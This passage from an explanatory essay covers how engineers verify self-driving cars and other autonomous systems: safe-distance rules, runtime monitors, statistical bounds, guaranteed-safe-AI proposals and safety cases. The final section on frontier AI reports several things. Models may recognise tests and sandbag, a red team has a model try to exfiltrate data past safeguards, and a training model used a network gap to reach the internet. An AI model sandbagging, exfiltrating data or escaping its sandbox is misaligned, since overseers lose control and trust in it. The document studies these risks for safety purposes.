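or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which we subtract because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car brakes at its hardest, 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second reaction time, then brakes gently at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.125 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres before stopping. The safe distance is the rear car's total minus the front car's, which is 40.375 metres.

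Different assumptions give very different distances:

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| The rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| The reaction time is 0.7 s, to allow for two missed frames | 46.7 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

As long as the gap is larger than d, the rear car may drive in any way. Once the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to start braking within its reaction time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. By the definition of d, it cannot hit the front car while braking, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. With several cars around, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each of them and applies the strictest one. These limits never conflict, because the rule never requires a car to speed up. Engineers therefore don't need to examine the joint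 states of all the cars.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars driving in the same direction and, separately, for cars approaching each other in one lane. It assumes that a car comes to a full stop before switching between forward and reverse.

### When the assumptions fail

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in five metres less than the calculation assumes. A rear car that started at the minimum distance and brakes gently will hit it at about 6 m/s. The rear car can't know how hard the front car can brake, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the value of B. A higher value covers more real cars but makes everyone keep a longer distance, up to the 65.4 metres in the table.

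A perception error is more serious. The software can apply the rule only to cars that the perception system detects. If the system misses the front car, the software calculates no safe distance and the rear car hits the front car at full speed. If the system detects the front car one second after it starts braking, the rear car hits it at about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h). The theorem is still true in both cases, but it doesn't apply because one of its assumptions has failed.

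Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception separately, by requiring at least two independent systems to detect every object. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to demonstrate a rate of one death in a billion hours. If the two systems fail independently, each needs to fail at most about once in 32,000 hours, which can be confirmed with the rule of three after 95,000 hours without a failure. But engineers can't assume independence here, just as they couldn't for several versions of a program. Heavy rain, for example, can interfere with a camera and a lidar at the same time.

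RSS also changes the property that engineers prove. A car in the middle lane of a motorway can't escape if the cars beside it swerve into it, so no software can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead guarantee that the car will never *cause* one, using a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They also prove that there would be no crashes if every road user followed their rules.

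This lets the car drive at a normal speed, because the model of other people can be much less cautious than one in which pedestrians may walk in any direction at 3 m/s. In RSS, a pedestrian standing in a residential street might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second, but then slows down at the same rate, so the car only has to stay 50 centimetres away from her. The model can also leave out the possibility that a child will dash out from behind a parked car. If one does, the car must brake as soon as the child is visible. The theorem still holds if the car can't stop in time and hits the child, because under RSS's rules the car is not responsible for the crash.

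### Checking the assumptions on the road

Engineers can have a program check some assumptions while the system runs. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a cruise control with four input signals: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Each signal is on or off, which makes 16 combinations. If the engineers assume that nobody presses both pedals at once, 12 are left. If the software crashes when both pedals are down, a proof that covers only those 12 combinations still succeeds, but the software fails the first time a driver presses both.

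Ferrando and colleagues write such assumptions in a formal language and use the same text to generate both the model for the proof and a runtime monitor. If the monitor finds a violation during testing, the engineers correct the model and repeat the proof. If it finds one on the road, it hands control to a person or a failsafe system.

A runtime monitor can also check the behaviour of a component that nobody can verify. In the architecture that Sifakis and Harel describe, this works as follows:

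1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, calculates a command.
2. A trusted monitor checks the command against a few essential safety properties.
3. If the command would break one of them, a switch replaces it with the command of a trusted fallback controller.
4. The fallback controller keeps the system safe, perhaps with reduced service, until the monitor finds that the untrusted controller has recovered. The switch then returns control to it.

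Sifakis and Harel distinguish this from an older design called Simplex, which they say moves the system to a safe state and shuts it down. Zheng and colleagues use the name for designs that switch between controllers.

Engineers don't have to model the untrusted controller, so its size doesn't matter. They do need a model of the physical machine (which control engineers call the plant) and of how long the fallback controller needs to make it safe. A car at 20 m/s whose fallback brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor reacts when a wall is 40 metres away, the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s, even though the monitor detected the danger correctly. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 metres. The monitor therefore has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong, and the RSS distance is one way to calculate when.

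### A monitor that has saved pilots

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The untrusted controller here is the pilot. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over, carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

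In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His aircraft went into a steep dive at over 600 knots, and the collision-avoidance system pulled it out. By 2021 the Air Force had credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. Its developers had ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

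The engineers needed a good model of how an F-16 recovers from a dive, but no model of why pilots fly into the ground, because the calculation is the same whether the pilot has fainted or lost track of his height. The hazard was also easy to locate, since mountains don't move and were already mapped. A monitor that protects a car from other cars has to find them with sensors. If it gets its list of objects from the same network as the controller, it will miss the same objects the controller does.

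The same idea has worked with a learned controller. In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated monitors that kept a taxiing aircraft safe despite defects in the neural network that steered it using camera images.

Cars also lack an obviously safe fallback. An aircraft can climb to gain more room, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. Even when stopping is safe for one robotaxi, a whole fleet doing it can block roads, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

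### Statistical substitutes for a model

When engineers can't prove that a perception network meets a condition, they can estimate how often it does. Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and engineers compare its estimates with the true distances in 99 scenes that were not in its training data. The 95th smallest of the 99 errors is 1.8 metres. For a new scene, the probability that the error is at most 1.8 metres is then at least 95%.

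If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, from smallest to largest, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In general, with n scenes and a permitted failure rate α, the engineers use the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. They don't need to know anything about the network or what causes its errors. They can include missed cars by counting each miss as an infinitely large error.

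The engineers could add 1.8 metres to the RSS distance, but they would have to be careful about what the 95% means:

- It is an average over all scenes. If 5% of scenes are at night, the bound may hold in every daytime scene and fail in every night-time one. Zheng and colleagues point to bounds that vary with the situation, but each situation then needs its own data.
- It requires the old and new scenes to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. A move to a new city breaks this assumption, and so does treating consecutive frames of one video as separate scenes.
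- Small failure rates need a lot of data. With 99 scenes, the lowest rate for which the method gives a finite bound is 1%. A rate of 10⁻⁸ takes about 100 million scenes.

Engineers can also fit a simplified model of the surroundings to recordings and measure how often it is wrong. Suppose the model predicts where nearby cars will be a tenth of a second later, and in 30,000 independently chosen cases it is never off by more than 5 centimetres. By the rule of three, the engineers can be 95% confident that its error exceeds 5 centimetres in fewer than one case in 10,000. If so, since a ten-second drive has a hundred steps, a proof that allows for a 5-centimetre error at every step covers at least 99% of such drives.

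This result applies only to situations like those in the recordings, and a new controller may drive the car into different ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this point to argue that a simulator that correctly predicts how often one driving program crashes may mispredict the crash rate of another that does something odd and confuses human drivers. Yet they would test their own perception system on recordings of human drivers, because they expect any reasonable way of driving to have only a minor effect on what the sensors record. This assumption is more plausible for sensors than for other drivers' reactions, but engineers would still have to check it.

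A planner can also make a model's errors more harmful by searching for the best plan. If it compares a million plans, the one that looks best will often be one whose risks the model underestimates. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a symbolic version of it at the same time, so that a verifier can reason about the symbolic version and correct it as the agent learns. It cites earlier work that measures the error of learned models, but presents the combination as a vision for future research.

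### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues disagree most directly with Sifakis and Harel. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in very capable AI systems, and that researchers should try to build the missing global model. The paper has seventeen authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Their approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. The world model is global, not an agent's picture of its surroundings. It should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, allow more behaviours than the real world does.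 The proof about the traffic light had to meet the same condition.

The verifier can check each plan that a neural network proposes and block the ones it can't prove safe, without analysing the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so a model of the world may be easier to understand than the AI system that acts in it. If so, engineers could do without a usable model of the learned component, and Premise 2 would no longer be an obstacle. Premise 4 would matter even more, because the safety proof would depend entirely on the model of the environment and the specification.

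Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through black-box simulators trained on data, to models derived from the laws of physics. The top option on this scale is a specification that holds in every possible world and so needs no world model. The limit on the railway's refunds is close to such a specification. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels count as strong guarantees.

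The paper's eight examples, which range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate, are problems still to be solved. For self-driving cars, the full specification would apply only in defined scenarios, and a smaller core of safety rules would apply everywhere else. Runtime monitors would check whether the assumptions about the car's surroundings still hold, and a backup system would take over if those assumptions failed. This is more ambitious than what Sifakis and Harel recommend for the parts of a system, but it has much the same structure.

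The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. Its first research grants, in 2024, paid mathematicians and computer scientists to work on languages for writing world models and specifications. The approach would need such languages, but developing them would not show that anyone can write an accurate model of an open environment.

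### Is the world too complex to model?

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has models of the most worrying threats accurate enough to connect those symbols to the world. Proving that a new molecule won't harm people, for example, would require a detailed model of the human body and data about its current state. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone cannot establish whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to observe.

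They give three replies to the general objection that the world is too complex.

Their first reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but driving has many steps. At ten steps a second and an ε of one in a million, the guarantee for an hour of driving is only 96.5%. Meeting Sifakis's target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Confirming that by observation would take 300 million hours without an error in the model, the same time needed to test the car itself. Some errors in the model would be harmless, so the real car might do better than the guarantee, but the proof could not show this.

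Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a set of possible behaviours instead of a prediction. In one such model, pedestrians may walk in any direction, but a car that relies on this model can hardly move.

The second reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate models of the world must be possible. But an agent can often succeed with a rough model by correcting its mistakes as it goes. A burglar can break into a house without predicting everything that could happen there, but a proof that nobody can break in has to cover every window. Even if a dangerous AI system contained an excellent model, people might not be able to read it.

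Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, they say, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. This is a good argument against expecting the same certainty from tests, but it doesn't show that tests and proofs need equally strong assumptions. Predicting Waymo's safety from its injury record requires assuming that next year's driving will be similar to last year's, but it doesn't require anyone to specify how pedestrians behave. The result is weaker than a proof would give, but more believable because it needs weaker assumptions.

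### Can anyone write the specification?

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss at length how hard it is to write specifications. To require that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, somebody would have to define harm and model what people do with the advice. Requiring that it never gives advice it *believes* to be harmful avoids modelling the consequences, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes. Sifakis's example of an agent that may be lying or ignorant raises the same problem.

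Replacing harm with something measurable is also risky. The railway might specify that its agent should minimise complaints, and the agent might do so by making the complaints form hard to find. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once somebody tries to optimise it. The specification could instead be learned from people's choices, but even with unlimited data, many sets of preferences can explain the same choices.

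Their main reply is that most other approaches to AI safety also have to state what the AI system should do. They also expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. This could make the work much faster, but a person would still have to decide which specification is right in each case.

One recommendation for self-driving cars is to set requirements for the whole system, such as "the car never touches a person". Engineers can write these without defining correct perception, but they still need that definition for a proof.

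The approach is most convincing for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the proof needs no biology, because the machine only compares strings of letters. But a proof that the machine will never make anything dangerous would require a complete model of the human body, which nobody has.

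### Where the assumptions move

Each method lets engineers leave something out of the model, but gives them something else to establish:

| Method | What engineers no longer have to model | What they have to establish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Relative verification | the inside of the learned component | how often the component meets its condition |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | other drivers' intentions | limits on how they brake and accelerate, and that perception finds them |
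| Runtime monitor with a fallback | the untrusted controller | how the machine recovers, and that the monitor's measurements are right |
| Conformal prediction | the causes of the errors | that new cases resemble the old ones |
| Learned abstraction | how the surroundings work | that the system stays in situations like those in the data |
| Guaranteed safe AI | the AI system that proposes the plans | an adequate world model and specification |

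On the road, all of these methods still depend on perception, and the evidence about perception comes from tests. Sifakis and Harel are therefore right that nobody can currently validate a whole self-driving car without testing it. But the proofs greatly reduce what the tests have to show. Engineers can measure how often the car fails to detect another vehicle for longer than the software can tolerate, instead of sampling every way a drive could end in a crash. They can look for these failures safely in recorded drives and repeat the measurement after every update to the network.

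## Safety cases: combining incomplete evidence into one argument

Before a driverless vehicle carries passengers, its developers may have a proof about its monitor, simulator results and a record of test miles. None of these shows on its own that the vehicle is safe, but somebody still has to decide whether to let it drive. To support that decision, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of aircraft and cars now write them too.

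### A safety case for a shuttle

Engineers build a safety case by dividing its main claim into sub-claims that are easier to support. They give evidence for each sub-claim, then argue why the evidence supports it and why the sub-claims together support the main claim. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument between them only look like assurance. In a good safety case, engineers also state the reasons each step could be wrong, which they call defeaters.

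Suppose a town wants to run four driverless shuttles between its railway station and its hospital, at no more than 18 km/h and never in snow. The main claim of the safety case is that the shuttles will injure people no more often per mile than human drivers do.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shuttle stops in time for anything it detects at least 7.5 metres ahead | a proof about the monitor, and brake tests | wet leaves may lengthen the braking distance |
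| 2. It detects people at that distance | 200,000 simulated crossings | simulated rain may be too easy to see through |
| 3. It rarely injures people in any other way | 30,000 test miles without an injury | an attendant was on board and may have prevented some |
| 4. The operator will notice if any of this stops being true | incident reports and a count of emergency stops | staff may not report minor incidents |

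The 7.5 metres allow for half a second to react and for braking at 2.5 m/s², which is gentle because passengers may be standing. The argument is that every injury must result from a failure to stop, a failure to detect somebody, or some other cause.

The "something else" includes a child who steps out from behind a van four metres ahead. The shuttle may detect her at once, brake exactly as proved, and still hit her. Sub-claim 3 has to cover this case, but the evidence for it is weak. By the rule of three, 30,000 miles without an injury only puts the rate below one per 10,000 miles, a limit about 27 times the human rate in the cities where Waymo operates. The first year of service won't settle the matter either, because if each shuttle drives 60 miles a day, human drivers covering the same total distance would have an injury crash only about once in three years.

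So the town should not accept this case yet. But the table shows which sub-claim needs work, and the town could remove the van by banning parking along the route.

Developers also have to set out in the safety case what happens when a doubt turns out to be justified. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect weakening brakes but cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid certain conditions or stop altogether. They mention "dynamic assurance cases", which developers would update as the system changes after release.

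### Why evidence does not simply multiply

The town's engineers have two imperfect lines of evidence, simulated crossings and a record of test drives, and might hope that together they add up to near certainty. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being unsound, meaning that it would look just as good if the shuttle were dangerous. If the two were independent, there would be only a 1% chance that both were unsound.

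The two lines are not independent, because the attendant braked several times during the test drives, and the engineers used the simulator to work out what would have happened if she hadn't. Suppose half of each line's 10% chance of being unsound comes from one flaw in the simulator, such as the unrealistic rain. Then there is a 5% chance that this flaw exists and makes both lines unsound. Each line's separate causes raise the chance that both are unsound to about 5.3%.

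A third line of evidence from the same simulator would hardly reduce this figure, and no amount of evidence from that simulator could bring it below 5%. Track tests with dummies in real rain would reduce it to about 0.5%, if they also had a 10% chance of being unsound but shared no flaws with the other evidence. Nobody can measure these percentages, but engineers can find out which pieces of evidence depend on the same simulator, map or team.

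Sub-claims combine differently because the main claim needs all of them to be true. If the engineers are 95% sure of each of the four, they can be between 80% and 95% sure that all four are true. Overlapping doubts help here, because sub-claims that are false in the same cases leave more cases in which all four are true.

Doubts about the argument also limit how low a failure rate it can support. Suppose a proof puts the rate at 10⁻⁸ per hour, but there is a 1% chance that one of its assumptions is false and the real rate is 10⁻⁴. The expected rate is then about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the proven figure. More work on the proof won't lower the expected rate much unless it makes the assumptions more certain.

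Good results can even reduce confidence, as Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 2007 for arguments with two lines of evidence. Suppose similar shuttles usually fail one simulated test in a thousand, and a new shuttle passes 10,000 in a row. A typical shuttle would do that about once in 22,000 attempts. The new shuttle may be exceptionally good, or the program that checks the test results may be broken.

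### What standards and regulators accept

None of the main standards and regulations for automated driving requires a global model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Three voluntary standards describe how to argue without one:

- UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics it must address. It sets no number of test miles and no pass mark.
- ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as when an autopilot mistakes the moon for a traffic light. Developers have to make known dangerous situations acceptably safe and show that unknown ones are rare enough.
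- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training data, and requires an assurance argument for them.

All three let the developer choose the mix of simulation, track tests and road tests, but the developer has to justify that mix and show that any simulator is good enough for its purpose. They also call for developers to monitor the vehicles after release.

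European Union Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, assess the credibility of its simulations and check the vehicle in physical tests. The manufacturer must also report on how safe its vehicles are in service.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems and to show that their virtual test tools are credible (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, lists simulation, track tests and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. The rules therefore require every kind of evidence in the shuttle example except the proof about the monitor. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the vehicles must drive at least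 as well as a competent human and record safety data.

The UN rules do not reduce all this to one number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, contrasts the safety case with a single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

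The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement, which does not include mutual recognition. In The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a UN official expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM gives a date about a month after the vote, but January fits the six months that the 1958 agreement normally allows for objections.

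肖 reports that China issued its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Shortly before the standard was approved, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) described minimum safety levels for each degree of automation, measures against misuse and overreliance, and standardised test scenarios. The scenarios build on the same "multi-pillar" approach as the UN rules, which combines simulation, track tests and road tests. A draft traffic law would also hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations that occur while the system is driving.

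Standardised tests, which Sifakis favours, are easier for a regulator to check, and they prevent a company from leaving out situations its car handles badly. But they can miss a crash like Apollo's at the yield sign, which happened only within a narrow range of distances. Regulators therefore have reason to combine standard tests with an argument about the situations that fall between the tested ones.

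### Waymo's case and Cruise's crash

*Building a Credible Case for Safety*, published in 2023 by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, describes the company's approach to safety cases. The main claim is that its self-driving cars pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo sets acceptance criteria for hazards from the vehicle's design, from its driving and from running the service. It makes predictions before it releases software and compares them with what happens on the road. Reviewers assess the argument from the top down, checking whether the criteria are sufficient, and from the bottom up, examining the evidence for each one.

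Waymo's published method doesn't let outsiders check the evidence behind a particular release. They can check its results through Waymo's crash record, which supports the claim about injuries but not every sub-claim. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about twenty times. Some of these violations happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, and the company issued a recall that December. Cameras on the buses revealed the fault, which injury statistics would have missed because no child was hurt.

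The Cruise crash of October 2023 shows that both the evidence and its reporting can fail. The robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, but then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Engineers from Exponent, a firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and had lost track of the woman. Pulling over was the fallback meant to make the car safe after a collision, so a safety case has to argue that the fallback itself is safe, including when somebody is under the car.

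Test miles were unlikely to reveal this fault. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles, so its chance of seeing such a crash was between 5% and 39%. An analyst who asked what happens if the car moves off with a person underneath could have found the problem without any test driving.

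California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, but the connection was faulty in some meetings and the employees had not told regulators about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that the employees had set out to deceive them. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety agency NHTSA also left out the dragging, and the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

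This matters for any safety case that relies on incident reports. In the shuttle example, sub-claim 4 assumes that the operator passes on bad news. If the operator doesn't, regulators will keep trusting the other three sub-claims even after they become false.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather engineers look for ways it could be dangerous.

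The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board, although the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the type. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer. The case also contained a mistaken assessment of the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

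One disaster can't show how often safety cases mislead people. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues found faulty reasoning in several published safety cases, though this doesn't show that the systems were dangerous. Nobody has run a controlled comparison with other ways of approving systems, so there is no good evidence on whether safety cases do more harm or good.

Another criticism is that safety cases rarely indicate how confident anyone should be in the conclusion. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a number of them in 2017 and found that they could easily give implausible results. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to approve critical systems. The calculation about the shared simulator flaw has the same weakness, since its answer depends on guessed percentages.

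Defenders of safety cases recommend independent assessment, and UL 4600 requires it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) also argues for outside reviewers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and wants them to examine how developers built a system as well as what it does. The researchers tried their procedure on a document-tagging tool and a housing allocation tool, and interviewed six experts. They found problems specific to each system but did not test whether the procedure prevents harm. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do its job properly. Besides independence, reviewers need time, access and a willingness to refuse approval.

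Developers can also write counter-arguments into the case, like the doubts in the shuttle table. This makes known problems harder to ignore, but it doesn't reveal problems nobody has thought of. To find those, UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show a claim to be false. If the shuttle's engineers predicted two emergency stops per thousand miles and the operator counts ten, something in the case is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. An indicator like this can give a warning long before injury rates could.

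### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers began to adopt safety cases in 2024 for their most capable general-purpose models. Researchers usually distinguish three arguments: that the model cannot cause a certain harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it if it tried (control), and that it would not try (alignment).

Few researchers so far base safety cases on alignment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) agrees with Mikita Balesni and colleagues, who in 2024 assumed that the model was misaligned instead of arguing that it was aligned. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of alignment because models may recognise tests. Inability arguments have a similar problem if a model deliberately underperforms, and they no longer hold when a more capable model arrives.

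Control arguments are easier to test. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched one for a company that uses an AI agent internally and fears the agent might smuggle out data. A red team, whose job is to attack the safeguards, gets a model to attempt this as skilfully as it can. The company must then argue that the red team brought out the model's full ability, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

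Suppose the safeguards catch 99% of the red team's attempts. If the company only blocks each attempt it catches and lets the agent continue, the agent has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the company shuts the agent down the first time it catches an attempt, the chance is about 1%. The claim therefore depends as much on what people do after an alarm as on how good the monitor is.

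Richard and colleagues conclude that existing evidence doesn't support broad claims about agents' overall behavior. They think narrower claims will be possible once the methods mature, for example that an agent stays within a defined mission or that software blocks certain actions. The limit on the railway agent's refunds is one example. They also propose giving evidence an expiry date and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

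On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a gap in the network settings to get limited access to the internet, which showed that the claim that the sandbox would contain the model was false. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines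 cover training but not deployment.

Several of the guidelines respond to the usual criticisms of safety cases. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes a dissent report, in which another member of the team looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case, and the company must be ready to pause training immediately if a new problem might invalidate the safety case.

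By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also cut its training systems off from the live internet and was having its strongest models try to break out so that engineers could find gaps in the isolation. IT之家 reports that a new control system can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of a command. Engineers can repeatedly test this narrow claim, but the 35 seconds start only after a person or monitor has noticed a problem.

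Feakins and colleagues criticise most earlier work on frontier safety cases for starting too late. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They also found a published safety case that links evidence directly to a claim, with no argument to connect them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that engineers in other industries usually list the hazards first and then argue about each, which the inability argument for scheming models did not do.

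OpenAI's proposal partly answers the first objection, because it moves the safety case into training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He argues that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. They agree that a bad one becomes "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

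Outside reviewers have begun to test some of the claims. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, one of which, Apollo Research, will examine four claims over four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists these claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if monitors can't detect that reasoning, attempts may have gone unnoticed.

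Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused.

Internal critics may be harder to protect. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI abruptly fired them from its safety and alignment staff, and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The letter gives only their side of the dispute. But if employees are afraid to disagree, OpenAI's dissent reports will lose much of their value, because the people who know a training run best will have a reason to leave out their most serious doubts.
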